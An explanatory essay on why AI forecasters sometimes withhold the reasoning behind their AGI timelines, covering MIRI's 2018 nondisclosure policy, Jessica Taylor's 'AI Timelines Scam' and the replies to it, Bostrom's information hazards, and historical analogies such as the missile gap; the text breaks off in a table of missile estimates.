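# Withheld Reasoning and Unverifiable Warnings in AI Timeline Debates

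## What is withheld, by whom and for what reason

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Forecasters define the target differently, so a date means little without the definition. A careful timeline gives a probability distribution over years, not a single date. Ajeya Cotra produced a well-known one in 2020 in a 169-page report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra put the chance of "transformative AI", which the essay treats as human-level AI, at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her report showed how she reached those figures, so readers who doubted them could challenge specific steps.

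Other people in the same debate state a conclusion but withhold their reasons. The researcher Jessica Taylor described this pattern in 2019. People say that AGI is probably near, and that they keep many of their reasons for thinking so secret because sharing them would help others build it sooner. This position is coherent, since a technical insight that persuades someone AGI is close may also help someone build it, and the better the reason, the stronger the case for keeping quiet. But the listener gets an unexplained warning, a claim of short timelines or high risk whose main reasons the speaker declines to give. The listener cannot check or correct such a claim, and has trouble distinguishing it from one that merely serves the speaker.

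### Four things a speaker can hold back

"Secret reasons" can mean that a speaker is withholding the forecast itself, the argument for it, the data behind the argument, or the fact that they are withholding anything. The listener's position depends on which of these is withheld.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field of AI safety, came close to withholding the forecast itself. In 2021 he published a long dialogue that attacked forecasts like Cotra's and explained why he did not name years. He thought the habit harmed clear thinking, and he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He also worried that it might be unwise to voice the feelings he had, since timelines had been bad for his own mental health and other people seemed to him less resistant. He did not give the reason in Taylor's pattern there, that a date from him would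 speed something up. He did concede that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050, but he also said he had never tried to force a median year out of himself, so what looks like withholding is partly that he had not worked out a number.

In an interview on 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, how researchers would have to rethink training so that machines could learn as people do. Sutskever said that he had a lot of opinions on the question but declined to share them because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them," according to *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Listeners therefore cannot judge whether his opinions are any good or how they bear on AI timelines. He did not offer them as grounds for a timeline,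 but they would still be relevant to one, because a person who knows how to close the gap between human and machine learning has reason to expect AGI sooner than a person who does not.

An organization can keep its research results private while making its general outlook public. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, decided to keep most new results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced the change and was meant to convey, in its author's words, "what I believe, but not necessarily why". The withheld results concerned the safety problem and were not evidence for a date, and the same text reports significant disagreement about timelines inside MIRI. That policy is no longer current, as MIRI has since shifted towards policy work and outreach, a change that readers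 discussed under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

The fourth silence is hard to illustrate, because a speaker who successfully conceals that there is a secret leaves no evidence of it. The closest example is ambiguous. In *Ilya Sutskever*, the earlier of his two interviews with the researcher, Patel asked what would come after generative models. Sutskever hesitated to say precisely, and guessed that the next approach would combine ideas from the past. When asked whether he had a specific one in mind, he answered, "It's hard to be specific." Someone who did not know could have said that, and so could someone who knew and preferred not to let on. In the 2025 interview, he said that he was declining to answer.

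A speaker can withhold one of these things without withholding the others. For example, a speaker could publish a full probability distribution, say that most of their confidence in it rests on technical reasons they will keep private and the rest on historical base rates, and then set out the base rates. The listener would still lack the central argument but would know how much of the forecast depends on it.

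### Grounds for silence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary people use to explain why they withhold their reasoning. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard, which forum writers often shorten to "infohazard", as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False technical claims can do damage too, but they fall outside the definition, so a speaker who calls the reasons for a short timeline an information hazard implies that the reasons are correct. The less sure the speaker is of them, the weaker this ground for silence becomes. Bostrom catalogued types of information hazard but did not try to work out how common or how serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Matching a piece of information to one of his types therefore does not settle whether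 anyone should suppress it.

Several of Bostrom's hazard types bear on the claim that sharing reasons could speed up AI. A data hazard comes from releasing specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and even showing that something is possible can encourage others to try. In AI, an example would be the remark that two known techniques fit together. An attention hazard arises when everything is already public but the speaker points to the part that matters, which saves a rival the search. Someone who wants to keep quiet can therefore still have a reason to do so when the material is already published. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences,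 whether or not any particular enemy or competitor exists. Taylor's pattern mainly involves development hazard, with the harm arising through shared ideas or attention.

Other reasons for withholding information have nothing to do with protecting the public. Bostrom's intellectual property hazard is the risk that competitors obtain a firm's knowledge and so weaken the firm's position. This risk gives a company a reason to hide a promising training method even if the method is safe. Contracts are a related but separate reason. Bostrom lists non-disclosure agreements among the tools firms use to protect their knowledge, and such an agreement obliges an employee to stay silent even when she thinks disclosure would hurt nobody. State secrecy corresponds to his enemy hazard, the danger that information strengthens an actual or potential enemy. An official or contractor with access to classified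 assessments may be unable to say what they contain.

Fear of ridicule is another reason for withholding information. Bostrom observes that some topics attract crackpots, and that serious academics may avoid these topics so as not to be taken for one. He calls the general type a signaling hazard. Embarrassment can also affect people who are already taking part in a discussion. He cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. Distress, the reason Yudkowsky mentioned, comes under psychological reaction hazard, in which information harms the person who hears it simply by being bad news.

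Reasons for withholding an argument differ in whom they protect. A speaker who fears that disclosure would speed up AI is trying to protect everyone, including the listener. A speaker who keeps commercial secrets is protecting the firm, and one who fears ridicule is protecting themselves. A listener who knew which reason applied would have some idea how far to trust the speaker's silence.

Listeners usually do not know why an idea is being withheld. Sutskever gave no reason when he remarked that there are ideas people do not discuss freely, and several reasons would fit. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) and about which little else is known. An idea about how machines could learn like people would be valuable to such a company, and it might also be dangerous if others had it.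 Both reasons for withholding it can be sincere at once, and when both lead to the same silence, observers cannot tell them apart from the silence alone.

Asking for an explanation may not help. A researcher may think that a certain line of work would bring AGI closer, and that one has to understand the work to see why. She cannot explain the danger without revealing what she considers dangerous, so outsiders cannot tell her apart from someone hiding a weak argument. Refusing to explain is also risky. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable, and that clumsy suppression often backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A careful speaker may therefore give a vague or innocuous reason, or none, which makes the warning even harder for the listener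 to judge.

### Checking later and never checking

Some claims that can't be checked today can be checked later. If a speaker says that AGI will probably arrive by a certain year, and says what would count as AGI, anyone can score the forecast at the end of that year, even if the speaker never reveals the reasoning behind it.

Yudkowsky is reluctant to give dates, but *Biological Anchors* notes that he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". Cotra gave 10% by 2031. If we ignore, for illustration, the small difference in dates and any difference in what the two meant, either outcome will favour one forecaster, and we can see which without examining anyone's reasons. If the event happens in time, Yudkowsky will have given it five times the probability that Cotra did. If it does not, Cotra will have given that outcome 90% against his 50%, or 1.8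 times as much. One result is not much of a track record, and it measures only the forecast's accuracy, since a person can be right about the year for a bad reason.

The larger drawback is that a forecast for 2030 can't be fully scored until 2030, when it is too late to serve as a warning. Published forecasts can be challenged earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the same blog, judges that Cotra's central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and puts the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, although neither 2031 nor 2052 had come. A speaker with hidden reasons can allow a similar early check by making predictions about the nearer future. In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky told his imagined opponents that he would expect people who really had secret knowledge about timing to be able to make bold predictions about what happens before the end.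 That is a fair demand, and it applies equally to his own side.

Some claims never reach a point at which they can be tested. "AGI is close", with no year or definition, is compatible with any number of uneventful years. If a speaker says that publishing an argument would have brought AGI forward, and the argument stays hidden, nobody can observe what publication would have done. A claim to have good reasons also cannot be checked while no one else has seen them. A successful forecast makes that claim more believable but does not show what the reasons were.

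### The speakers and the three views

Most of these warnings come from three kinds of speaker, whose likely reasons for withholding details differ. Research nonprofits such as MIRI have no product to protect, so commercial secrecy is a less likely motive, though they do depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Staff at AI companies may have seen results that outsiders cannot obtain, and their contracts may bar them from describing those results even if they think disclosure would serve the public interest. Company leaders have similar access but can often decide what their firm publishes, so their silence is more of a choice. They also have the most to gain when investors believe that their company is close to a major advance.

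There are three main views on withholding the reasons for a warning. Some people think it is sometimes right, because revealing certain reasons would harm the public more than it would inform them, by speeding up AI or helping someone misuse it. Sceptics think unexplained warnings deserve little weight, because secrecy can hide motivated reasoning (reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests without noticing) as easily as it can hide knowledge. Others want the speaker to disclose the reasons in confidence to an arbiter, a third party who then tells everyone else how good they are.

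## The case for withholding reasons that could speed up AI

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work. MIRI explained its policy at length, so the policy is a good source for the strongest arguments for withholding. It covered safety research, not forecasts, and the arguments that also apply to timelines came a year later, in replies to Taylor.

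### MIRI's closed research

MIRI called its new research "nondisclosed-by-default" and usually released results only when it expected a specific benefit to safety. Much of the undisclosed work belonged to research directions that MIRI had begun in 2017. One of these was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train modern AI systems. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand and steer from the start. MIRI already favored secrecy a year before this policy, when it listed "research closure" among the marks of a project fit to build AGI, along with strong operational security and trustworthy command (MIRI, 2017).

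Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, gave five reasons for the policy. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or its prospects. Its ideas were still half-confused, and few outsiders would gain much from hearing them. Its researchers would make faster progress if they spent less time explaining their ideas and defending their intuitions to a wide audience. They also worried that their insights might help others make AI more capable, and had noticed that they thought more freely when they could set that worry aside. Even when a fear turned out to be silly, the policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its safety only before making it public.

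Only the last two reasons concern danger. The others would also apply to harmless research that was hard to explain. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced Faraday's understanding to a few equations.

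Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic is a way of computing with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, so its discoverer could publish without worry. Probability theory, however, was central to how researchers found modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build a system that recognizes cats in photographs without thinking much about probability. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own insights would resemble, and finding out might take five or ten years. Soares concluded that MIRI should release its insights cautiously and possibly very late.

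The fear of helping others build AI is a weaker reason for secrecy if AGI is near. Soares pointed out that if existing methods were already about to produce AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence attempts to build it. He would not rely on this, because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. Anyone who took the secrecy as a sign that MIRI had private evidence for an early date would therefore have misread it.

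The claim about thinking freely rests on researchers' own reports. Many said they avoided having ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that their brainstorming ranged more widely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The researchers favoured the policy, and nobody measured whether the extra ideas were good. Still, they were better placed than anyone else to notice that they were holding back.

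Soares's caveat "not necessarily why" meant that he was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person to the same strategy. To that extent, readers had to take the policy itself on trust. But he was open about its drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get useful criticism and raise money, and it would do less to help researchers elsewhere.

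### Techniques X and Y

In a 2019 reply to Taylor, a MIRI employee gave the simplest argument for keeping the reasons behind a forecast private, stressing that the view was personal. Suppose a researcher thinks that AGI is near because technique X and technique Y would fit together neatly. If she says so in public, she may help make her forecast come true by prompting someone to combine them. The employee thought that scientists who knew something about whether nuclear weapons were possible had been sensible to keep quiet for similar reasons.

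In a hypothetical field with 200 established techniques, there are 19,900 possible pairs. A researcher who says only that some pair would bring AGI close leaves a rival with all 19,900 to consider. If she names one technique in the pair, 199 possibilities remain, and if she names both, the rival no longer has to search. Experts would dismiss most of the pairs at a glance, so she would save them less work than these numbers suggest, but naming the techniques would still reveal far more than saying that such a pair exists.

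The employee admitted that someone may already have tried to combine X and Y and found that it doesn't work, and that a researcher who never mentions the idea will not find out. The employee therefore thought private discussion was much better than none.

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), went further and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI. She argued that far more people, with far more money, were trying to make AI powerful than were trying to make it safe, so she expected an idea useful to both groups to help the wrong one more. She worried even about ideas that were already public, because people could always pay more attention to them. She conceded that researchers had no suitable channel for sharing their work privately and advised them to keep it to themselves. At MIRI, by contrast, closed research was meant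 to help colleagues talk to each other.

Critics of such norms, including the AI researcher Beren Millidge, doubt that this much secrecy is wise. One person who replied to Leake was sympathetic to caution but thought she had overestimated how much ideas matter. This person argued that the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct. Ideas that greatly advance AI are hard to find, and there are so many candidates that researchers ignore nearly all of them unless they come with strong experimental evidence or a highly respected person's endorsement.

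If that is right, most people who think that X and Y fit together could say so without doing any harm, because nobody would act on it. A famous researcher's endorsement could do harm, because it would make the pair stand out from all the others. So the people with the best excuse for hiding their reasons are often those whose warnings listeners would take most seriously anyway. An obscure forecaster who claims that an explanation would be too dangerous has a much weaker case, unless the explanation includes evidence that would convince people regardless of who presented it.

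Some critics would accept silence about X and Y if the speaker explained why it was necessary. Another participant in the 2019 exchange argued that even this may be too much to ask of a researcher, Alice, who cannot explain the danger without revealing the dangerous idea. If listeners assume that she is lying or deceiving herself, she must either publish what she correctly believes to be dangerous or accept undeserved damage to her reputation. She may also start to avoid topics that could put her in this position, much as MIRI's researchers had avoided certain ideas. In a field with few researchers, that could be a serious loss.

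A critic replied that Alice could describe a historical or hypothetical case, or show the material to someone whom both she and the doubter trust. The critic thought that a person who refused to do any of this was very unlikely to be in the right. I find this persuasive for general explanations, because the argument about X and Y clearly explains why someone might keep quiet, and it names no techniques. Alice's difficulty is real when a listener wants to know whether her particular idea is dangerous, but it is hardly ever a reason to say nothing at all.

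A partial explanation can also mislead. The MIRI employee imagined having five reasons for privacy, of which only three were easy to state. A listener who hears only those three may refute them and conclude that there is no case for privacy. It might be more accurate to say only that the considerations together favour privacy. The speaker could say that the list is incomplete, but that can cause problems too. The employee gave the example of a student who hides some of her views because she hopes to advise governments one day. If she announces under her own name that she is hiding them, a future employer learns that there is something to look for.

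### Obstacles that nobody names

People who think AGI is further away can have the same problem. A forum post that argued AGI was close asked readers with technical knowledge whether they believed any major obstacles remained that AI companies could not reliably overcome with their resources. It asked those who did to say so in the comments without saying what the obstacles were.

One commenter defended the request by arguing that talking about an obstacle is pointless if you are wrong about it and brings the end closer if you are right. Another suggested that building AGI might require removing several obstacles, with each researcher aware of only some of them. Researchers working separately would discover the others slowly, but if they pooled their lists, they could work on everything at once. A sceptic who carefully explained why AGI will take decades would then be giving them a list of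 things to fix.

However, the first half of the dilemma leaves out good reasons to discuss obstacles. A sceptic who is wrong about an obstacle may be corrected if she shares it. Other people also need to know about obstacles to plan. One commenter noted that obstacles affect how much time is left and what the first AGI systems will be unable to do. Another, who expected AGI within about four years and hoped to be wrong, asked readers to share obstacles privately and promised never to use them to make AI more capable.

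The danger also depends on how well known the obstacle is. A weakness that every AI company is already trying to fix is not much of a secret. One commenter thought that people could take the principle of doing no harm too far, but agreed that a public forum was the wrong place to discuss a bottleneck that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had failed to notice. This rule is much narrower than the one the authors proposed.

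The wider rule distorts the discussion. One reader wanted to write a reply naming some obstacles but held back because others had implied that it would be dangerous. When that happens often enough, newcomers see detailed arguments that AGI is near and few detailed replies, even if many experts have replies in mind. The authors added that the situation was worse than they had described but gave no reasons either, so readers could not weigh one set of undisclosed reasons against the other.

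### Publishing part of a forecast

A participant in the 2019 exchange proposed a compromise in which forecasters would publish their distribution, state what share of it rests on private arguments, and explain the rest, including any base rates (how often comparable things have happened).

With some made-up numbers, suppose that a speaker puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%. She says that 70% of the weight comes from private arguments and 30% from base rates, and she shows that the base rates alone would give 15%. If she took a weighted average, a listener can work out the figure *h* that her private arguments must imply on their own:

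0.7 × *h* + 0.3 × 15% = 50%, so *h* = 65%.

A listener who ignores the private arguments is left with the base-rate estimate of 15%. One who gives the private arguments a weight of 35%, half of what she gives them, and base rates the other 65% gets 32.5%. The listener can't tell whether the private arguments justify her 65% estimate, but he can see how much it affects the result, and he can challenge the 15% in the ordinary way.

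Few people forecast by taking a weighted average, so a statement like "70% private" is probably a rough description of a judgement the speaker made in some other way. It is still much more useful than a bare warning, and the percentage alone seems unlikely to help anyone build AGI. The participant who proposed the compromise thought there was very little harm in saying which kinds of reasoning one found persuasive, though even published base rates might somewhat help people trying to advance AI.

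The same participant wanted more disclosure than this and cited a precedent. About two decades earlier, writers could have withheld the idea that an AI might improve itself in a rapid loop, because it might encourage researchers to build such a system. The participant thought publishing the idea had clearly been right. The participant may be right, but the precedent does not settle the question, because nobody knows what researchers would have done if they had never read about the idea.

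### What an outline gives away

The MIRI employee doubted that one can safely publish the outline and hide the details, because a strategy implies technical facts. If a group suddenly puts most of its effort into biosecurity, for example, observers can infer something about how it ranks biological risks against those from other sciences. Similarly, a well-informed researcher whose forecast puts most of the probability on the next three years is in effect saying that existing methods are nearly enough.

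The employee's example was the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the Shuttle would save money, but the figures did not support this. Soviet planners inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when they found out what the use was. The employee suggested that if there had been a secret use, the planners might well have discovered it by asking what the Americans knew that they did not.

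The Space Review's *Target Moscow* describes a 1976 study of the Shuttle by Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, two mathematicians at the Soviet Institute of Applied Mathematics. They calculated that the orbiter made up about two thirds of the mass that the Shuttle put into orbit, so a disposable rocket of similar size could carry roughly three times the payload. They reasoned that the Shuttle must have some advantage other than launching payloads. They noticed that it could steer about 2,000 kilometres off its path during descent, which would let it return to a Californian base after a single orbit. They concluded that it could dive towards Moscow, release a nuclear bomb and fly home.

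They were right to doubt the savings, but nearly everything they inferred from this was wrong. The Shuttle had no bomb bay on its underside, and its crew could not open the payload doors on top during re-entry. The implausible cost figures were not a cover story either, because the Americans "were lying to themselves", according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*.

The study also did not cause the Soviet leadership to build its own shuttle, Buran, although people have often claimed it did. The leadership approved Buran on 17 February 1976, nine days before the institute printed the first version of the study. But the decree listed countering the adversary's military use of space among Buran's aims, and at least one other Soviet institute had also believed the promised savings were a cover story. The Space Review concludes that Buran was primarily a response to a perceived military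 threat from the American shuttle.

So the employee was right that rivals study a strategy, notice when the stated reasons are inadequate and sometimes act on what they infer. The example is much weaker evidence that they would have found a real secret. Sikharulidze was an expert on re-entry, and the secret weapon he thought he had found depended on re-entry. He also dismissed a good deal of accurate public information about the Shuttle's civilian purpose. People who try to guess why an AI researcher won't explain a forecast could easily make the same kind of mistake.

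A complete absence of information can also be a clue. According to a story often told about the Soviet atomic bomb, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign journals, and inferred that a secret weapons programme was under way. If the story is accurate, Flerov's inference was better supported than the mathematicians', because there are few innocent explanations for a busy field suddenly falling silent, and a great many for a government exaggerating the savings from an expensive project. Even so, he could have learned from the missing papers only that a programme probably existed, not how to build a bomb.

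The change would have given the programme away. This suggests an advantage of MIRI's policy that Soares did not mention. If a group publishes everything except its dangerous results, the gaps show outsiders where to look, but keeping most results private by default hides the important ones among the dull ones. MIRI announced its policy, so outsiders knew that it thought it might discover something worth hiding, but they could not tell which topic was sensitive.

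### How the closed research turned out

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's step would be useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Some of that data came two years later, when Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They had been moving too slowly, given how far off they thought AGI might be and how hard they thought the alignment problem was. Soares didn't know whether they had carried out the research badly, the problem was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong.

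This is weak evidence about whether secrecy was a mistake. Critics outside MIRI might have found a flaw in the theory early, or they might have taken up the researchers' time with misunderstandings, as Soares had feared. Because the work was private, outsiders can't say which of his three explanations is correct. The failure makes it less likely that publication would have sped up AI much, though a method that fails to make AI safe can still contain an idea that makes it more capable.

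The evidence on funding is better, and it suggests that Soares was too pessimistic. MIRI reported about $6.4 million in support during 2020 and held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because that support had been strong. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, nearly four times the figure it had given for 2017, roughly $1.9 million. Some donors may have stayed away because they could not see the work, but enough others were willing to fund research they could not inspect.

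In 2020, most of MIRI's other research was also private by default, and MIRI warned that its published work was not representative of the whole. Over the next few years, it began to share much more of its thinking about AI risk. One staff member explained that MIRI had become less confident about the best way forward and now thought things were more likely to go well if the wider community had more candid conversations. Its leaders also had more time to write because they were no longer concentrating on their own alignment research.

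In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had been more receptive to their warnings than they had expected. Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In 2018 MIRI was trying only to make research progress, so it could leave most people unconvinced. Now it wanted governments to stop an industry, and it had to give them reasons. MIRI did not say that it had been wrong to worry about helping others build AI, but an argument that AI is dangerous usually contains much less technical help than a research result does.

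At least one employee still defends the earlier attempt. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, this person said that a 2020/2021 research push, apparently the same work or its continuation, was the right bet even though it "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee was more enthusiastic about the book Yudkowsky and Soares had since written for the general public.

MIRI also measured the disagreement about timelines that Soares had mentioned in 2018. In the autumn of 2023, it polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using the definition from a public forecasting question. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher answered 52. MIRI published these figures without the individual researchers' reasons.

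## The case for discounting warnings that come without reasons

Taylor, who had once worked at MIRI, published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam" in July 2019. In it she attacked forecasters who kept their reasons secret, and argued that social and financial pressures were pushing people towards early dates for AGI.

Taylor began with a conversation about an AI organization that she did not name. The organization claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and that many of its reasons were too dangerous to share. A colleague told her that this was a really good lie, "a lie that can't be disproven". She thought he had immediately identified the most likely explanation.

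One reader guessed that the organization was MIRI. If so, the summary was rough, because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and the results it withheld concerned safety. The colleague was also only partly right, because anyone will be able to check the forecast in 2039, even if the reasons stay hidden.

### Money, threats and critics

Taylor's first argument was that the leader of a large project has to persuade someone to fund it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon. She gave the example of Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away. The European Union later made his Human Brain Project one of its largest research programmes, but no one had simulated a human brain by 2019.

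Fear of a rival can also bring in money. Taylor wrote that the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in nuclear missiles around 1960, was a lie the US Air Force told to justify building more missiles. Her other example was the Fifth Generation project, which Japan started in 1982 to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the Defense Department began a large programme partly to meet the Japanese challenge. By 1992 the Japanese project was ending with many of its goals unmet. Taylor quoted a New York Times report from that year in which some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government research funding.

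That is anonymous testimony about other people's motives, so it is fairly weak evidence. Japan had also announced the project openly, so Americans who exaggerated it did not need to claim secret knowledge, and doubters could go and look at what Japan was building. The example shows how a frightening forecast can attract money, but we can learn little from it about forecasts whose reasons are hidden.

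Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk. People said that somebody else, perhaps DeepMind or China, would soon build AGI without making it safe, so their own side had to build it first and discuss its strategy in private. She pointed out that anyone who says this is also claiming a right to resources. If the threat is exaggerated, they get more than they should, and the community becomes worse at noticing real threats.

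Taylor's last argument was about how critics are treated. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of his day were inadequate, and he later recalled that colleagues in the field did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Her modern example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long said that deep learning (training large neural networks on data) was not enough for reasoning. Several researchers criticized Marcus when he tweeted that Yoshua Bengio now seemed to agree with him. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, objected that Marcus had not been the first to say it and had offered no solution. Taylor thought it unfair to demand a solution, because critics of short timelines would then have to supply a new reason to expect AI soon each time they made a criticism.

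Lipton replied that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. He said he liked much of the essay and was a friend of Marcus. The two often argued because Marcus tended to speak hopefully about AGI in the fairly near future, and Lipton was considerably more sceptical. Taylor had thought he was defending short timelines against Marcus's doubts. She thanked him and added a note to the essay.

Taylor's conclusions were more limited than her title. She was not certain that AGI would take more than 20 years, and she allowed that some researchers might have private information that it would come sooner, though she thought this unlikely. She attributed most of what was going on to motivated reasoning, with few people consciously lying. Even so, she wrote that people were being duped into believing a lie, and that it had become a major one, since a survey had found that 73% of technology executives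 expected AGI within ten years.

### Everyone has a motive

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to Taylor's use of the words "lie" and "scam". He expected she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everyone else. He thought her essay made the same switch. Taylor answered that she did not know how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was lying to his investors, but she did know that he ran a pyramid scheme.

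Taylor has a point if the listener only wants to know how much to trust a forecast, because a sincere forecaster whose hopes have distorted her judgement may be just as wrong as a liar. But the difference matters a good deal when the listener decides what to do next. A sincere forecaster may be glad to show her reasoning to someone she trusts, and may change her mind if someone finds a mistake in it, while a liar has every reason to avoid having her reasoning examined or corrected. Calling a sincere forecaster a fraud also makes her less likely to cooperate.

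Alexander's more serious objection was that somebody could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, or about the biases of Democrats or Republicans. If a critic can find examples of bias whether or not a view is mistaken, finding them should not change anyone's mind very much. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying in public, which would at least have measured the pressure in both directions.

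Taylor denied that she could have written an equally good essay on the opposite bias without lying. She compared her essay to a case in court, where a judge does not give up just because a lawyer can argue for anything, since some cases are stronger than others. That is true, but a judge hears both sides before deciding which case is stronger, and Taylor's essay presented only one.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, countered that in her experience long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Many of them worried that the field would lose credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters", earlier periods when funding for AI research fell sharply. They saw long timelines as suitably sceptical and more respectable. She listed prominent researchers who had said that AGI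 was far away, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. An academic who predicted in 2019 that AGI would arrive within 20 years was therefore taking a professional risk.

Taylor accepted this as a reason to expect distortion in favour of mainstream opinion and said people could model it alongside the others. The two pressures probably affect different people. A founder looking for investors gains from predicting an early date, while a professor whose grants depend on the field's reputation may lose from it.

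Alexander also said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so he could not learn much about them from the optimism of businesses. Sarah Constantin, a writer who worked on practical uses of deep learning, thought nonprofits and academics had even stronger incentives than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. Think tanks sell advice, she argued, and the best way to advertise it is to describe a technology with great opportunities and great risks. She acknowledged that AI might really have both.

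Some people have a more innocent reason for sounding as if they expect AGI soon. The MIRI employee who had imagined techniques X and Y pointed out that concentrating on early scenarios can make sense even if they are not the most likely. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each extra piece of work is worth more. Someone who spends all day preparing for AGI in five years may give it a probability of only 10%. Another reader warned that people should work out the probabilities before weighting them by importance. This is sensible advice because the two are easy to confuse.

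The same employee noticed a problem with the debate. Taylor had said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had believed the technical arguments for short timelines. But people who think those arguments are strong, and dangerous to repeat, will not answer her, so a lack of replies is weaker evidence against the arguments than it seems.

### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, rejected much of Taylor's evidence but accepted part of her conclusion. He thought her examples of bias and ostracism were weak and selective, and he was willing to bet against the survey of executives. But he agreed that most people trying to work out what is true should base their views mainly on public information and give little weight to supposed secrets. He also thought it good to be sceptical of people who claim to have secret information that makes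 their own work very important.

This is a better rule than treating the speaker as a fraud, since a listener can follow it without deciding whether anyone is honest. The speaker's own importance matters because people tend to believe that their work is important whether or not they have secret evidence for it. So when they say that they do, the listener learns fairly little. (How little depends on how often people with and without good reasons make such claims.)

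The rule can be hard to apply, because a forecast may serve a speaker's interests in one way and hurt them in another. An early date for AGI makes a safety group's work sound urgent, which helps with donors. But as Soares had acknowledged, it would also have left MIRI's theories little time to have any influence. A listener who considers only one of these effects will be too suspicious or too trusting. The rule is easier to apply when all of the speaker's interests favor the claim, as when the head of an AI company tells investors that unpublished results put it close to AGI.

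Listeners who follow Christiano's rule will sometimes ignore a real secret. They would have given little weight to a physicist who hinted in 1942 that governments might soon have atomic bombs. But Christiano did say "mainly", so his rule leaves room for a little attention to such hints.

### What happened in the missile gap

Taylor covered the missile gap in one sentence. The full history supports her suspicion of the Air Force, but it complicates the case for judging forecasts by the forecaster's motives.

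The argument was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In a 1968 review included in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, who had been responsible for many of the official estimates, concluded that they had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. A May 1961 memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records what each agency had predicted a year earlier. Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) contains the sharp correction.

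| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | Possibly 500 by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 in mid-1961 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 in mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 at the time |

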